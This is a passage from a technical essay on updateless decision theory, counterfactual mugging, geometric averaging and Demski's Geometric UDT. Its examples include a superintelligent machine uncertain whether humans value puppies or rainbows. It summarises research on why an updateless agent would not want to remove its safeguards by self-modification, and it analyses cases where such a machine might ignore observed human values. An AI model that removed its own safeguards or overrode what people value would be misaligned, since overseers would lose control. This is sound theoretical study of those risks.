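Wei Dai set out his theory five months later in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He treats the agent as a program whose input is everything it remembers and observes, and the world as a larger program that runs the agent. Given an input, the agent works out how the world would run for each output the agent could give. It then picks the output with the highest expected utility under its original probabilities, without ruling out any worlds.

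In Dai's model of the mugging, the agent starts with $100 and its utility equals its balance. If it pays, it has nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way.

Such an agent can still learn. In Dai's second example, it draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white, and predicts the chance of red before each draw. It scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best policy is to predict the proportion of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball the agent predicts 4/9, as a Bayesian would. It needs no updating step, because a prediction made after one sequence of draws doesn't affect the score after a different sequence. In the mugging, what the agent would do on tails affects its balance on heads, so ignoring the heads branch changes the decision.

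In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study which agents would not want to rewrite themselves. This matters for AI safety because a safeguard is of little use if the system wants to remove it. They prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. Their main assumption is that utility depends only on how a policy behaves, not on how the agent computes it. Every policy that includes self-modification therefore has the same utility as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

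This proof doesn't require the score to be an arithmetic average. An agent that scored policies by G would also give equal scores to policies with the same results, so it would have no reason to modify itself either. Wanting an agent that doesn't modify itself may therefore be a reason to choose from the prior, but it isn't a reason to prefer either E or G over the other.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every act in advance, leaving later selves no real decisions for the earlier self to trust. They prove similar results for Dai's original version, which chooses one act at a time, but these need stronger assumptions about how well the agent's separate choices fit together.

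### Which prior to use

If an agent chooses by its prior, its decision depends on what it thought was likely before it met Omega. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who never asks for anything but gives you $10,000 if you would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33.

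An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega as irrelevant just because it has already met Omega. It has to argue that No-mega was always much less likely, or that a being who would reward paying was just as likely as one who would reward refusing. Another commenter took the first approach, arguing that "Omega appears" is a more probable story than "Omega appears while No-mega watches".

How Omega makes its prediction also matters. In an example from Demski and colleagues, the stakes are $10 and $100, the coin's bias is unknown, and you see some practice tosses before the real one. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of the result on which you are asked to pay is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages what you would do over every set of practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore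 them and pay. An updateless agent therefore behaves as if it had updated on evidence when Omega's prediction takes that evidence into account.

This is harder to apply to an agent that hasn't finished thinking. Its earliest beliefs, for example about mathematics, may be almost arbitrary, and a policy chosen using them may be terrible. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that benefits it, but they only conjecture which conditions on its beliefs would ensure this.

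### When the policy looks absurd

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a related theory, functional decision theory, gives insane recommendations in several cases. One involves blackmail, and another involves a predictor that fills transparent boxes according to what it expects you to do.

A variant of an example by William MacAskill illustrates the objection. You have to take one of two boxes. The right box will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. You can see that the left box contains a bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor put the bomb there only because it predicted that you would take the right box, and it makes a mistake one time in a trillion trillion. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box. An agent with that policy almost never finds a bomb and avoids the cleaning, but an agent who does find one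 burns to death.

If you average geometrically and death has a utility of exactly zero, a policy with any chance of death scores zero under G, so you take the right box. But if death has even a tiny positive utility, raising it to the power of one in a trillion trillion gives a number almost indistinguishable from 1. For example, suppose that dying is worth a millionth as much as living, and that the cleaning reduces the value of your life by one part in ten thousand. G then recommends the left box too. Setting the utility of death at zero avoids this, but it also makes every policy with some risk of death equally worthless, including any policy that involves leaving the house.

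### Averaging geometrically over wealth

An agent that uses G over its final wealth, judged before the toss, pays Omega if

(W − 100)(W + 10,000) > W²

where W is its starting wealth. Multiplying out gives 9,900W > 1,000,000, so it pays if W is more than about $101. With $1,000, for example, the policy of paying scores √(900 × 11,000), or about $3,146, compared with $1,000 for refusing. Dai's agent has only $100, so paying would leave it with nothing on tails, and under G it refuses.

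But this calculation uses the probabilities from before the toss. Once the agent has updated on tails, each act has only one possible result, and the geometric average of one number is that number. The agent compares W − 100 with W and refuses to pay, however rich it is, and so does a Kelly bettor who updates. *On The Independence Axiom* describes an agent that maximizes the growth of its wealth as updateless about how that wealth unfolds. Such an agent can evaluate its bets as one plan, but it would pay Omega only if it also counted a branch that it knows didn't happen.

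Dai's updateless agent doesn't violate independence by paying, even though it would rather keep $100 than lose it and prefers a plan that includes losing it. The axiom doesn't apply because, unlike the couple's two plans, the plans to pay and to refuse also differ on heads, where only an agent that would pay gets the $10,000.

G makes a bigger difference when the prize is small. If Omega offers only $101 on heads, Dai's agent still pays, because the policy is worth 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100 = $0.50 more than refusing. The agent that uses G pays only if

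(W − 100)(W + 101) > W²

which simplifies to W > 10,100. In general, with a cost of c and a prize of P, it pays if its wealth is more than cP/(P − c).

| Starting wealth | Prize | Pay: E | Pay: G | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $5,950 | $3,146.43 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $101 | $1,000.50 | $995.44 | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | $101 | $20,000.50 | $20,000.25 | $20,000 |

The wealth threshold comes from caution about money, and other cautious agents have one too. An updateless agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth would accept the deal with the $101 prize if it had more than about $5,050. As with the bet on the biased coin, the agent that uses G here maximizes expected logarithmic utility, which Dai's theory allows because it doesn't specify the utility function. The same caution lowers the threshold in the example with practice tosses. An agent with $100 that uses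 G pays only if the chance of the result on which it has to pay is below 0.87. Without that caution, the threshold would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

Garrabrant's version, in which each self averages arithmetically over the agent's own randomization, gives slightly different results. If the agent can pay with probability q, and Omega then gives it the $10,000 with probability q on heads, the agent maximizes (W − 100q)(W + 10,000q). With $100 it pays with probability 0.495, so the tails self expects $50.50 and the heads self expects $5,050. It always pays if it has at least about $202. An expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility and only $100 would refuse this gamble, as it would refuse the all-or-nothing bet on the coin.

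### Asking the tails self to agree

The agent that uses G over wealth treats its heads self and tails self as two parties, and sets the zero for each at having no money. If they were negotiating, the natural disagreement point would be what happens when the agent refuses. Relative to that point, a policy of paying would gain the heads self $10,000 but lose the tails self $100, so the two would not agree to it. Paying with a small probability doesn't help, because even a 1 percent chance of paying costs the tails self an expected $1.

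This is the same formula as before, with W replaced by how far each self is above its zero point. If the zero point is having no money, an agent with $1,000 can trade some of the tails self's money for a larger gain to the heads self. If the zero point is what each self gets when the agent refuses, any payment would put the tails self below it.

Demski and colleagues remark that you can think of updateless decision theory as utilitarianism applied to your possible selves. On that view, the tails self gives up a little so that the heads self can gain a lot. Garrabrant's complaint about exploitation then applies to the tails self, and the heads self can't compensate it, as in the bet on the coin.

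But refusal is a demanding disagreement point. If we had used "not betting" as the disagreement point for the biased coin, the tails self would have blocked the $20 stake on heads, along with every other bet that the agent might lose. Garrabrant avoided this by setting the zero at having no money. To let the tails self veto the mugging but not the bet, we would need to explain why it is entitled to its $100 in the mugging but not in the bet. One possible reason is that the bettor chose to bet before the toss, whereas Omega asks only afterwards. But a defender of paying would reply that the policy is worth choosing even if you had no chance to choose it beforehand.

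### Two muggings on one toss

The tails self has a reason to agree if the heads self has to pay as well. Suppose Omega runs a second mugging on the same toss with the faces swapped. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks you for $100, and it gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. This is the original form of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* develops into a stronger case. Always paying leaves you $9,900 richer either way, while always refusing leaves you where you started.

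Both selves are $9,900 better off paying than refusing, so they agree to pay. They agree however we average, since paying is better in each branch. Neither self has to care about the other, because each gets its own reward.

But the agreement doesn't enforce itself. The table gives the tails self's gain, and the heads self faces the same choice.

| | Heads self would pay | Heads self would refuse |
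|---|---|---|
| Tails self pays | $9,900 | −$100 |
| Tails self refuses | $10,000 | $0 |

The tails self is $100 better off refusing, whatever the heads self would have done. An updateful agent that treats the two choices as unconnected therefore refuses on both sides and gets nothing. To get the $9,900, it has to stick to the policy it would have chosen beforehand.

An evidential agent may get the money without being updateless. If it believes that its choices on heads and tails are strongly correlated, it pays on tails because paying is good evidence that it would have paid on heads. But it observes something different in each case, so it is not guaranteed to act the same way. One proposed fix is to ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the two choices are no longer symmetric.

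The two-sided case doesn't show that you should pay in Nesov's original problem, because it rewards both selves. Someone can accept a trade in which both selves gain and still reject one in which the tails self only loses.

The two-sided case also shows why it may matter whether an agent chooses one act at a time or a whole policy. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that must press a red or green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it chooses one press at a time and expects the other to be red, it presses red, though pressing green both times would be better.

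An agent with $100 that uses G over wealth can get stuck in the same way in the two-sided mugging. If it expects to refuse on heads, paying on tails would leave it with nothing there, so it refuses on tails too and ends up with $100. If it expects to pay on heads, it pays on tails and has $10,000 either way. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once always finds the better plan. Dai's agent, which adds the branches instead of multiplying them, doesn't get stuck here, because paying on tails raises its total by the same amount whatever it would do on heads.

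### Caring about money in the other branch

So far, each self has cared only about its own money, like the players who wanted games in their own world. If each self instead wants to maximize the total money across the two branches, as the saver wanted to maximize total saving, one mugging is enough for them to agree to pay. A policy of paying raises the total by $10,000 − $100 = $9,900, so both selves prefer it to refusal, which is the disagreement point. If the prize is $101, the total rises by $1, and they still agree. With these preferences, bargaining gives the same answer as Dai's agent at every prize above $100, whatever the agent's starting wealth.

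The tails self would pay willingly, without a policy to bind it, because it still wants there to be more money on heads even though it knows the coin landed tails. This makes it hard to tell an updateless agent from one whose selves care about other branches, since both pay. They may describe themselves differently, though. The updateless agent sticks to a policy it chose from the prior, while the other agent has a preference that learning about the coin doesn't change.

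The tails self might also care only partly about the heads branch, valuing a dollar there at a fraction k of a dollar in its own. It then agrees to pay $100 for Nesov's $10,000 prize if 10,000k is more than 100, which means k above 1 percent. With a prize of $101, k has to be above about 99 percent. Someone who cares a little about the other branch should therefore accept Nesov's offer and refuse the smaller one. An agent that uses G over wealth could make the same two choices, but it would accept the $101 prize if it became rich enough. Extra money would not change the choices of an agent with partial concern.

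This concern is harder to justify here than in the five worlds, where a saver might reasonably care about lives in other worlds if those worlds are real. Nesov's deterministic coin lands tails in nearly every real branch, so someone who pays because they care about the heads branch cares about money in an outcome that they believe occurs in almost no real branch. Someone might instead care about people across all the possibilities they once thought likely. But then their prior measures how much they care about each possibility, as probabilities do on Greaves's view of branching worlds.

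### What each part contributes

The table compares agents that start with $1,000. The selves in the last two rows use refusal as their disagreement point.

| Agent | One mugging, $10,000 prize | One mugging, $101 prize | Two muggings, $10,000 prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| E over wealth, from the prior | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| G over wealth, from the prior | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| E or G over wealth, after updating | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, if it treats its choices as unconnected |
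| Two selves, each caring about its own branch | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Two selves, each caring about both branches | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The prior accounts for the difference between the first two rows and the third. An agent that cares only about its own wealth has no reason to pay once it stops counting the heads branch, whichever average it uses. The choice between E and G affects how good the deal has to be. Like ordinary risk aversion, it can make an agent that would otherwise pay refuse when the prize is small or the agent is poor.

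The grouping determines whose agreement the policy needs. In the fourth row, the selves choose a policy before the toss, but the agent still refuses a single mugging because the tails self doesn't gain from it. So choosing from the prior is not enough to make an agent pay if each of its selves cares only about its own branch and can veto the deal.

The units can be hypotheses that each give the coin even odds, as in Demski's *Geometric UDT*, rather than the faces of the coin. The agent then averages arithmetically over the toss within each hypothesis and geometrically across hypotheses, with refusal as the disagreement point. Under every hypothesis, a policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950, or $0.50 if the prize is $101, so paying is better than refusing in both cases.

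## Puppies or rainbows: an updateless agent unsure of its values

The hypotheses in the last example agreed on everything that mattered to Omega's offer, so paying was a gain under all of them. Hypotheses are harder to reconcile when they disagree about what is worth having. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (updateless decision theory) addresses this case. Demski starts from the views that a machine superintelligence should be updateless, since otherwise it would have a reason to rewrite itself, and that it has to learn human values by observing people, because we can't write them all down. These views seem to conflict, because learning sounds like updating.

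In his example, we have narrowed human values down to puppies or rainbows, and we think each is equally likely. In rainbow-world, humans value rainbows, so a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth nothing. In puppy-world, humans value puppies, and a universe full of rainbows is worth nothing. A universe full of puppies is worth only 90 there, because puppies are harder to make. Within three seconds of being switched on, the machine will have seen enough of us to know which world it is in.

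The machine can make either thing in either world, so it has four policies.

| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make whichever humans don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make whichever humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The best policy is to find out what humans value and make that. There is no conflict so far, because an updateless machine can choose this policy from its prior, just as Dai's agent planned in advance to predict 4/9 after one red ball.

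### Nosy neighbors

In this version, rainbows count only in a world where humans value rainbows. But someone who loves rainbows might also want there to be rainbows in the world where people love puppies. Demski uses the name "nosy neighbors" for hypotheses on which what happens in other worlds matters too, and he credits the discovery and the name to the LessWrong user Diffractor. Suppose both hypotheses are nosy and count the other world exactly as much as their own. *Geometric UDT* then gives these values:

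| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make whichever humans don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make whichever humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless machine now makes rainbows even if everyone it observes wants puppies. The outcome depends on how the values are scaled, as it did when Tom got all the cookies. If a universe of puppies were worth 101, the machine would always make puppies.

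This can happen even if the hypotheses are only partly nosy. If each gives the other world a fraction k of the weight it gives its own, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50k and learning is still worth 95, so learning is worse when k is above 0.9. If a universe of puppies were worth only 10, learning would be worth 55 and would be worse when k was above 0.1.

Demski argues that values can be nosy even though a utility function scores a world only by the facts in that world, because one world can contain good evidence about another. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world. If mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics already contains close enough descriptions of both worlds. The Game of Life is a mathematical grid of cells that evolves by simple rules, and anyone who cares about its patterns themselves, not just the copies running on actual computers,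 has nosy values. Beliefs can have the same effect. If Omega creates or destroys puppies in puppy-world according to what the machine would do in rainbow-world, then someone who cares only about puppies in their own world has a stake in what happens in both worlds.

Demski had raised the problem seven years earlier as abramdemski, in the comments on *Complete Class* (2018). There, cousin_it thought such values irrational and not worth modelling. He imagined a man who thanks Zeus for telling him that cows have feelings, and who adds that eating them would be wrong even if Zeus had told him they had no feelings. Diffractor disagreed, arguing that someone who looked at a mathematical universe whose inhabitants had decided that torture was good could reasonably hope for a cosmic ray to flip the sign of an agent's utility function there. But Diffractor also thought that putting such values into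 the prior of an updateless machine would be a bad idea, for the reason the table shows.

One remedy is to leave out the nosy hypotheses. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* suggested a "cheap fix" of this kind, in which the machine wants only its own output, not the whole set of possible worlds, to match the values it observes. Demski doesn't want to give nosy hypotheses probability zero, because human values may well be nosy. If they are, a machine that excluded those hypotheses would be certain of something false about us.

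### Open-minded updatelessness

Another remedy is to let the agent revise its prior. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed this on LessWrong in July 2023 and called it open-minded updatelessness. They worried about an AI that commits to a policy before it has thought of every relevant possibility, perhaps to do so before its rivals.

They illustrate the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. A driver gets 0 if she keeps going and the other swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other keeps going, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first but can predict her perfectly, so if her policy is to keep going whatever happens, he will predict this and swerve. She adopts that policy without having thought of the possibility that he is crazy and will keep going regardless, and then she sees him keep going.

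A closed-minded updateless driver ignores the new possibility, sticks to her policy and crashes. An open-minded one asks what probability p she should have given to the other driver being crazy if she had thought of it at the start, and follows the policy that was best by that prior. A policy of keeping going is worth −10p and a policy of swerving if he keeps going is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 0.1. If p is 0.05, she keeps going and crashes. An updateful driver would swerve whatever p was, because the other driver has already kept going. The open-minded driver changes her prior to cover the new possibility, but she doesn't update it on what she has seen.

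Other people can exploit this. If her revised p would be above 0.1, a sane driver who foresees that she will change her mind can keep going on purpose, so she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé, Clifton and Kollin also define a version that refuses to revise its policy when revising would make it exploitable. They prefer the exploitable version, because the other can hold an agent to a policy that the agent considers bad under its revised prior.

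They left open whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well. Demski defended open-mindedness in a 2024 essay, but says it was mostly motivation and lacked a concrete proposal, which *Geometric UDT* is meant to supply. It addresses a slightly different problem, because it changes the weights of hypotheses already in the prior, whereas the driver had left one out. If humans turn out to value waterfalls and nobody had thought of that, the waterfall hypothesis is not part of the bargain.

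### Bargaining between the hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation, as the donor did with her moral theories. The method has four steps:

1. Split the prior into hypotheses H₁, …, Hₙ. Here there are two, one for each thing humans might value.
2. Work out the policy π_b that an updateful agent would follow. This is the disagreement point. Here it is to make whichever thing humans value, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis.
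3. For each policy π, calculate its gain under each hypothesis. This is its expected utility if the hypothesis is true, minus the expected utility of π_b if the hypothesis is true.
4. Choose the policy with the largest product of gains:

(E[u | H₁, π] − E[u | H₁, π_b]) × … × (E[u | Hₙ, π] − E[u | Hₙ, π_b])

Each hypothesis is a single party to the bargain, as in the mugging with hypotheses as parties. Demski says he uses the Nash solution mostly out of habit and that other solutions might work. Much of the result depends on the disagreement point, which guarantees each hypothesis at least what it would get from an updateful machine.

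The strength of this guarantee depends on the updateful policy. Demski suggests either an updateful agent that maximizes expected utility or one that uses Thompson sampling, in which each hypothesis controls the machine with probability equal to its current weight. The two agents act alike when the evidence is conclusive, but suppose it is right only 80 percent of the time and a universe of puppies is worth 500. After evidence for rainbows, the expected utility of making rainbows is 0.8 × 100 = 80 and that of making puppies is 0.2 × 500 = 100. The expected utility maximizer therefore always makes puppies, and the rainbow hypothesis's baseline in the bargaining is zero. Under Thompson sampling, the machine in rainbow-world makes rainbows with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, whatever puppies are worth.

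In the second table, always making rainbows gains 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and loses 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Always making puppies does the reverse. Dividing the universe doesn't help, since replacing puppies with rainbows in either world always trades the two values at the same rate. No policy is better under both hypotheses, so the machine keeps the updateful policy and makes whatever humans value, as we wanted. But it is indifferent between this and making whatever humans don't value, which is also worth 100 and 90, because under fully nosy hypotheses it doesn't matter which world the rainbows are in.

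### When a trade is possible

The bargain departs from the updateful policy only if the worlds are suited to producing different goods. Suppose the machine can make twice as much of each good in the other good's world, so 180 worth of puppies in rainbow-world and 200 worth of rainbows in puppy-world.

| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
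| Always make puppies | 0 | 270 | 135 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Make whichever humans don't value | 200 | 180 | 190 |
| Make whichever humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Swapping gives 200 and 180 instead of 100 and 90, so the gains are 100 and 90 and their product is 9,000, the highest available. This exchanges worlds between the two hypotheses, much as the donor example exchanged the spring and autumn budgets between two causes. An ordinary updateless machine would also swap, since swapping has the highest expected value, 190. Only an updateful machine would fail to swap.

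The three kinds of machine all act differently from one another if rainbows are twice as productive in puppy-world but puppies are no more productive in rainbow-world. An updateful machine still makes whatever humans value. An ordinary updateless machine always makes rainbows, for an expected value of 150. Swapping would give 200 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis, which is no gain under the latter, so the bargain has to include more puppies. If the machine fills rainbow-world with puppies and a share y of puppy-world with rainbows, the gains are 200y − 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90(1 − y) under the puppy hypothesis. Their product is largest at y = 3/4, which gives 150 under the rainbow hypothesis and 112.5 under the puppy hypothesis.

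The people in these worlds might find the result hard to accept. Those in rainbow-world get only puppies, and those in puppy-world have three quarters of their universe used for rainbows. The policy serves them only if they care as much about the other world as about their own.

### Weighting by probability

Demski also offers a version in which each gain has the hypothesis's probability as its exponent:

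(gain under H₁)^P(H₁) × … × (gain under Hₙ)^P(Hₙ)

With two hypotheses at even odds, this selects the same policy, but the weighted and unweighted versions differ if we split the rainbow hypothesis into two identical ones with probability 0.25 each. The unweighted product then contains the rainbow gain twice, and the best value of y in the last example rises from 3/4 to 5/6. In the weighted product, the two exponents of 0.25 add up to 0.5, so the best value of y stays at 3/4.

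Demski claims only that the weights make the solution less dependent on how we partition the prior, since merging hypotheses that differ can still change the solution. If we treat puppies and rainbows as two possibilities within a single hypothesis, we maximize only the ordinary expected gain. In the second table, the machine would then always make rainbows, for a gain of 100 − 95 = 5.

More probable hypotheses count for more even when the gains are below 1. One commenter worried that the reverse was true, because raising a number below 1 to a small power gives a bigger result than raising it to a large one. But the scale of a hypothesis's gains cancels when options are compared, as Tom's 1,000 did. Doubling the gain under a hypothesis with probability 0.9 multiplies the score by about 1.87, and doubling the gain under one with probability 0.1 multiplies it by about 1.07, however small the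 gains are.

### The fair prior

Demski calls the connection with Garrabrant's work "a bit weak", because his proposal is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and geometric rationality isn't. He relies on complete class theorems, which he explained in his 2018 essay.

We can plot each policy as a point, with its value under the rainbow hypothesis on one axis and its value under the puppy hypothesis on the other. The machine can also choose between two policies at random to reach any point on the straight line between them, so the points it can reach form a convex shape. If the machine can't improve on a policy under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, the policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape, and some straight line touches the shape there without cutting through it. The line's slope gives a weight for each hypothesis, and the policy maximizes expected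 utility with those weights as probabilities.

Randomizing matters to the argument. In the essay's example, one act is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, another is worth 10 and 1, and a third is worth 2 in both. Neither of the first two acts is better than the third in both worlds, yet the third doesn't have the highest expected value under any prior. A coin toss between the first two is worth 5.5 in each world, so the third act isn't Pareto optimal when randomizing is allowed.

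The policy that maximizes the product of gains lies on the edge, so it is the best policy under some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, and calls the one that reflects what the machine believes the honest prior. For the second table, the honest prior gives each hypothesis 50 percent, while the fair prior gives rainbows 9/19, or about 47 percent, which makes a universe of rainbows and a universe of puppies count equally. Demski argues for the fair prior because the honest one may lead the machine to ignore what humans value, even given overwhelming evidence of it.

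A commenter on the 2018 essay, jessicata, had already pointed out a limit of such arguments. Some prior can rationalize any policy on the edge as the best, but that doesn't mean the prior could have selected it. She gave Nash bargaining as an example, and Demski basically agreed. The point applies to *Geometric UDT* in the example with productive rainbows, where the fair prior gives rainbows 9/29, or about 31 percent. Under that prior, every way of dividing puppy-world between puppies and rainbows is equally good, and the machine uses three quarters of it for rainbows only because that maximizes the product of gains.

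The fair prior also depends on the options, and is 47 percent in one example and 31 percent in the other. A machine that bargains once, over a complete policy, and then keeps to the result is safe from exploitation. A machine that recalculated the fair prior whenever its options changed would have the same problem with independence as Alice and Bob, who could also have avoided it by setting their weights only once. Demski's contrast with Garrabrant is therefore about how often an agent uses the product; the scores have the same form.

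Demski thinks the same method can handle uncertainty about which prior is correct. If we treat "humans value puppies" as a statement about the world, uncertainty about values becomes uncertainty about facts. When a commenter asked whether the correct prior would then depend on your values, Demski said it would, because probabilities in an updateless theory feel more like a "caring measure" that expresses how much the agent cares about each branch. On that reading, changing the honest prior to a fair one is more like deciding how much each possibility should count than like deceiving yourself.

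### Should the machine just make rainbows?

The first objection to Demski was that always making rainbows is the right answer to the second version. The commenter argued that if the value of puppies and rainbows under each hypothesis doesn't depend on which world we are in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

Demski replied that the 50 percent could mean two things. If our preferences are best represented as half for rainbows and half for puppies, he agreed that the machine should make rainbows. But if we have definite values and don't know which they are, he thought the machine should serve the true ones. The commenter asked whether the second case doesn't reduce to the first if both hypotheses are nosy. Demski thought the crux was whether we should always maximize our explicit estimate of expected utility or may choose acts that we know are better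 by our true values without knowing what those values are. He compared the second option to frequentist statistics, which looks for methods that work well whatever the true frequency is. He wrote that *Geometric UDT* is better according to your true values, "whatever they are".

That claim is too strong if the alternative is always making rainbows. If our true values are rainbows and they are fully nosy, always making rainbows is worth 200 and the bargain is worth only 100. The claim holds if we count only what happens in our own world, where always making rainbows is worth 100 or nothing and learning is worth 100 or 90. But then the hypotheses aren't nosy, and an ordinary updateless machine would have learned anyway. Demski came close to accepting this in an earlier draft, left beneath his reply, where he wrote that the case for tying the machine's values to ours relies on our values not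 being nosy.

He can still say that always making rainbows would be a catastrophe if we love puppies, and an avoidable one, since the machine could see that we do. The tails self made the same complaint. Giving up 100 in the good case to save 90 in the bad one makes sense if we owe something to each hypothesis, but not if we only want the highest expected value. Demski mentioned two other ways to justify it but developed neither: treating uncertainty about values as the kind to which we can't assign probabilities, and taking a more thoroughly geometric approach.

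### Two losses that make a gain

Another commenter pointed out that the formula can count two losses as a gain, as the product did when Maya and Tom's cookies were thrown away. This happens in Demski's first table. The updateful policy achieves the highest possible value under each hypothesis, so its gains are zero and so is their product. Making whichever thing humans don't value loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other. The product of those losses is 9,000, so the formula, taken literally, selects the worst of the four policies.

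The commenter thought we could easily assume this problem away. If we follow Nash and allow only options that leave nobody below the disagreement point, the machine in the first table keeps to the updateful policy and gets 95, as an ordinary updateless machine would.

### Opposed hypotheses

Demski identified the remaining problem himself. Suppose swapping worlds would give gains of 100 and 90, but the prior also contains a hypothesis on which humans love snow and another on which they hate it equally. Any policy that is better under one of these is worse under the other. A policy that isn't worse under any hypothesis must therefore give both snow hypotheses a gain of zero, so the product of the gains is 100 × 90 × 0 × 0 = 0. The machine is then indifferent between the swap and the updateful policy. Weighting by probability doesn't help, even if the two snow hypotheses have a probability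 of one in a million, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

A commenter asked whether one conflicting pair of hypotheses really spoils the whole bargain, since ignoring the pair would be an improvement that hurts nobody. Demski said it does, unless he had made an error. The question suggests a repair: set aside hypotheses that can't gain, require only that they don't lose, and multiply the gains of the rest. This handles exact opposites, but if the two are only nearly opposed, each might be able to gain a tiny amount. Doubling that tiny gain would then count as much in the unweighted product as doubling the 100, and the machine might give up much of the swap to do it.

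A hypothesis can block a trade without being opposed to any other hypothesis. Suppose we add a rainbow hypothesis that isn't nosy. The updateful policy already gives it 100 in its own world, so it has nothing to gain from the swap and would lose all 100. Setting it aside doesn't help, because the swap would still make it worse off. The trade between worlds is therefore available only if every hypothesis in the prior is at least somewhat nosy, which no one could guarantee about human values.

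A broad prior makes this worse. If every possible utility function has an exact negative in the prior, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no policy is an improvement under every hypothesis. He suggests that the machine might then serve a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that includes human values with very high probability. But a hypothesis outside the coalition is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as it would under an updateful machine, so whoever chooses the coalition has to be nearly sure, before the machine has observed us, that it includes our values.

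## Rules proposed for placing the boundary

For each of the eight cases, the table lists what the agent averages arithmetically inside a unit, which units it averages over geometrically, and how the agent's behavior changes if the boundary moves.

| Case | Inside (arithmetic) | Outside (geometric) | If the boundary moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing cookies | What may happen to each person | Maya and Tom | With both people inside, Tom gets ten cookies instead of five |
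| Job offer | Whether the offer comes | Alice and Bob | If they average over people first, the fallback is Boston instead of Atlanta |
| Biased coin | The bettor's own randomizing | Heads self and tails self | With the coin inside, the stake is $100 instead of $20 |
| Urn | Which ball comes out | What the urn contains | With the contents inside, a bet on the urn that is all red or has none is worth $50.50 instead of $10 |
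| Donation | The facts, under each theory | Moral theories | With the theories inside, cause B gets $100 instead of $40 |
| Work and play | For the saver, which world you are in | The saver, and a player in each world | With one player for all worlds, you work all day in worlds 3 to 5 and never in worlds 1 and 2 |
| Counterfactual mugging | The toss, under each hypothesis | Hypotheses | With the heads and tails selves as units that can each veto, the agent refuses to pay |
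| Puppies or rainbows | What would happen if a hypothesis were true | Hypotheses about human values | With fully nosy hypotheses merged, the machine makes rainbows whatever humans want |

We can't reproduce this table by sorting uncertainties into kinds. Ordinary chance is inside for the job offer, the urn and the mugging, but outside for the biased coin. In the five worlds, uncertainty about which world you are in is inside for the saver but outside for the players.

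### Where the parts may exploit each other

Garrabrant bases the boundary on consent, drawing it around a cluster when we are willing to call it one person whose parts may exploit each other. He says he endorses his subagents exploiting each other in some contexts but not others, and he feels the same about his family, his country, his species and his branch of an Everettian universe.

He compares this to the idea of a widening circle of moral concern. The circle of exploitation might widen too, though he isn't sure we should want it to. Even if we did want that, we might keep it small for now, while we are still exploring and learning. He says he is only offering a language for these questions.

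The criterion fits the cookie example, since Maya hasn't agreed to go without for Tom's sake. It also fits the saver in world 1, who is happy for you to work elsewhere. But it is hard to decide whose consent counts. Garrabrant writes of what he endorses, which is the view of the whole agent, not of its parts. In the coin bet, a person who enjoys risk might endorse staking all $100 before the toss, while the self who sees tails would object afterwards. In the couple's case, Bob accepts Atlanta after bad news only if he still counts the worlds where he got the job, which the players of worlds 4 and 5 refuse to do. We therefore have to know how much a part cares about other worlds before we can use its consent to place the boundary.

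Garrabrant's remark about learning gives a different reason for small clusters. An agent that merges the wolf hypothesis with the true one may never find out that there are no wolves. This reason applies when the agent can try things and see the results. It doesn't apply to the donor, because the results of her gift won't show her which moral theory is true.

### Where units can't be compared

Another rule is to average geometrically over parties whose utilities have no common unit, and arithmetically otherwise. Nash's scale invariance and Moulin's result about the product both support it. The rule fits the cases of Maya and Tom, Alice and Bob, the donor's theories, and the saver and the player.

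This rule fails for the coin, the urn and the mugging, where everything is measured in dollars. It also can't explain why the players in the five worlds should be separate, since an hour of games in world 1 and an hour in world 5 are easy to compare.

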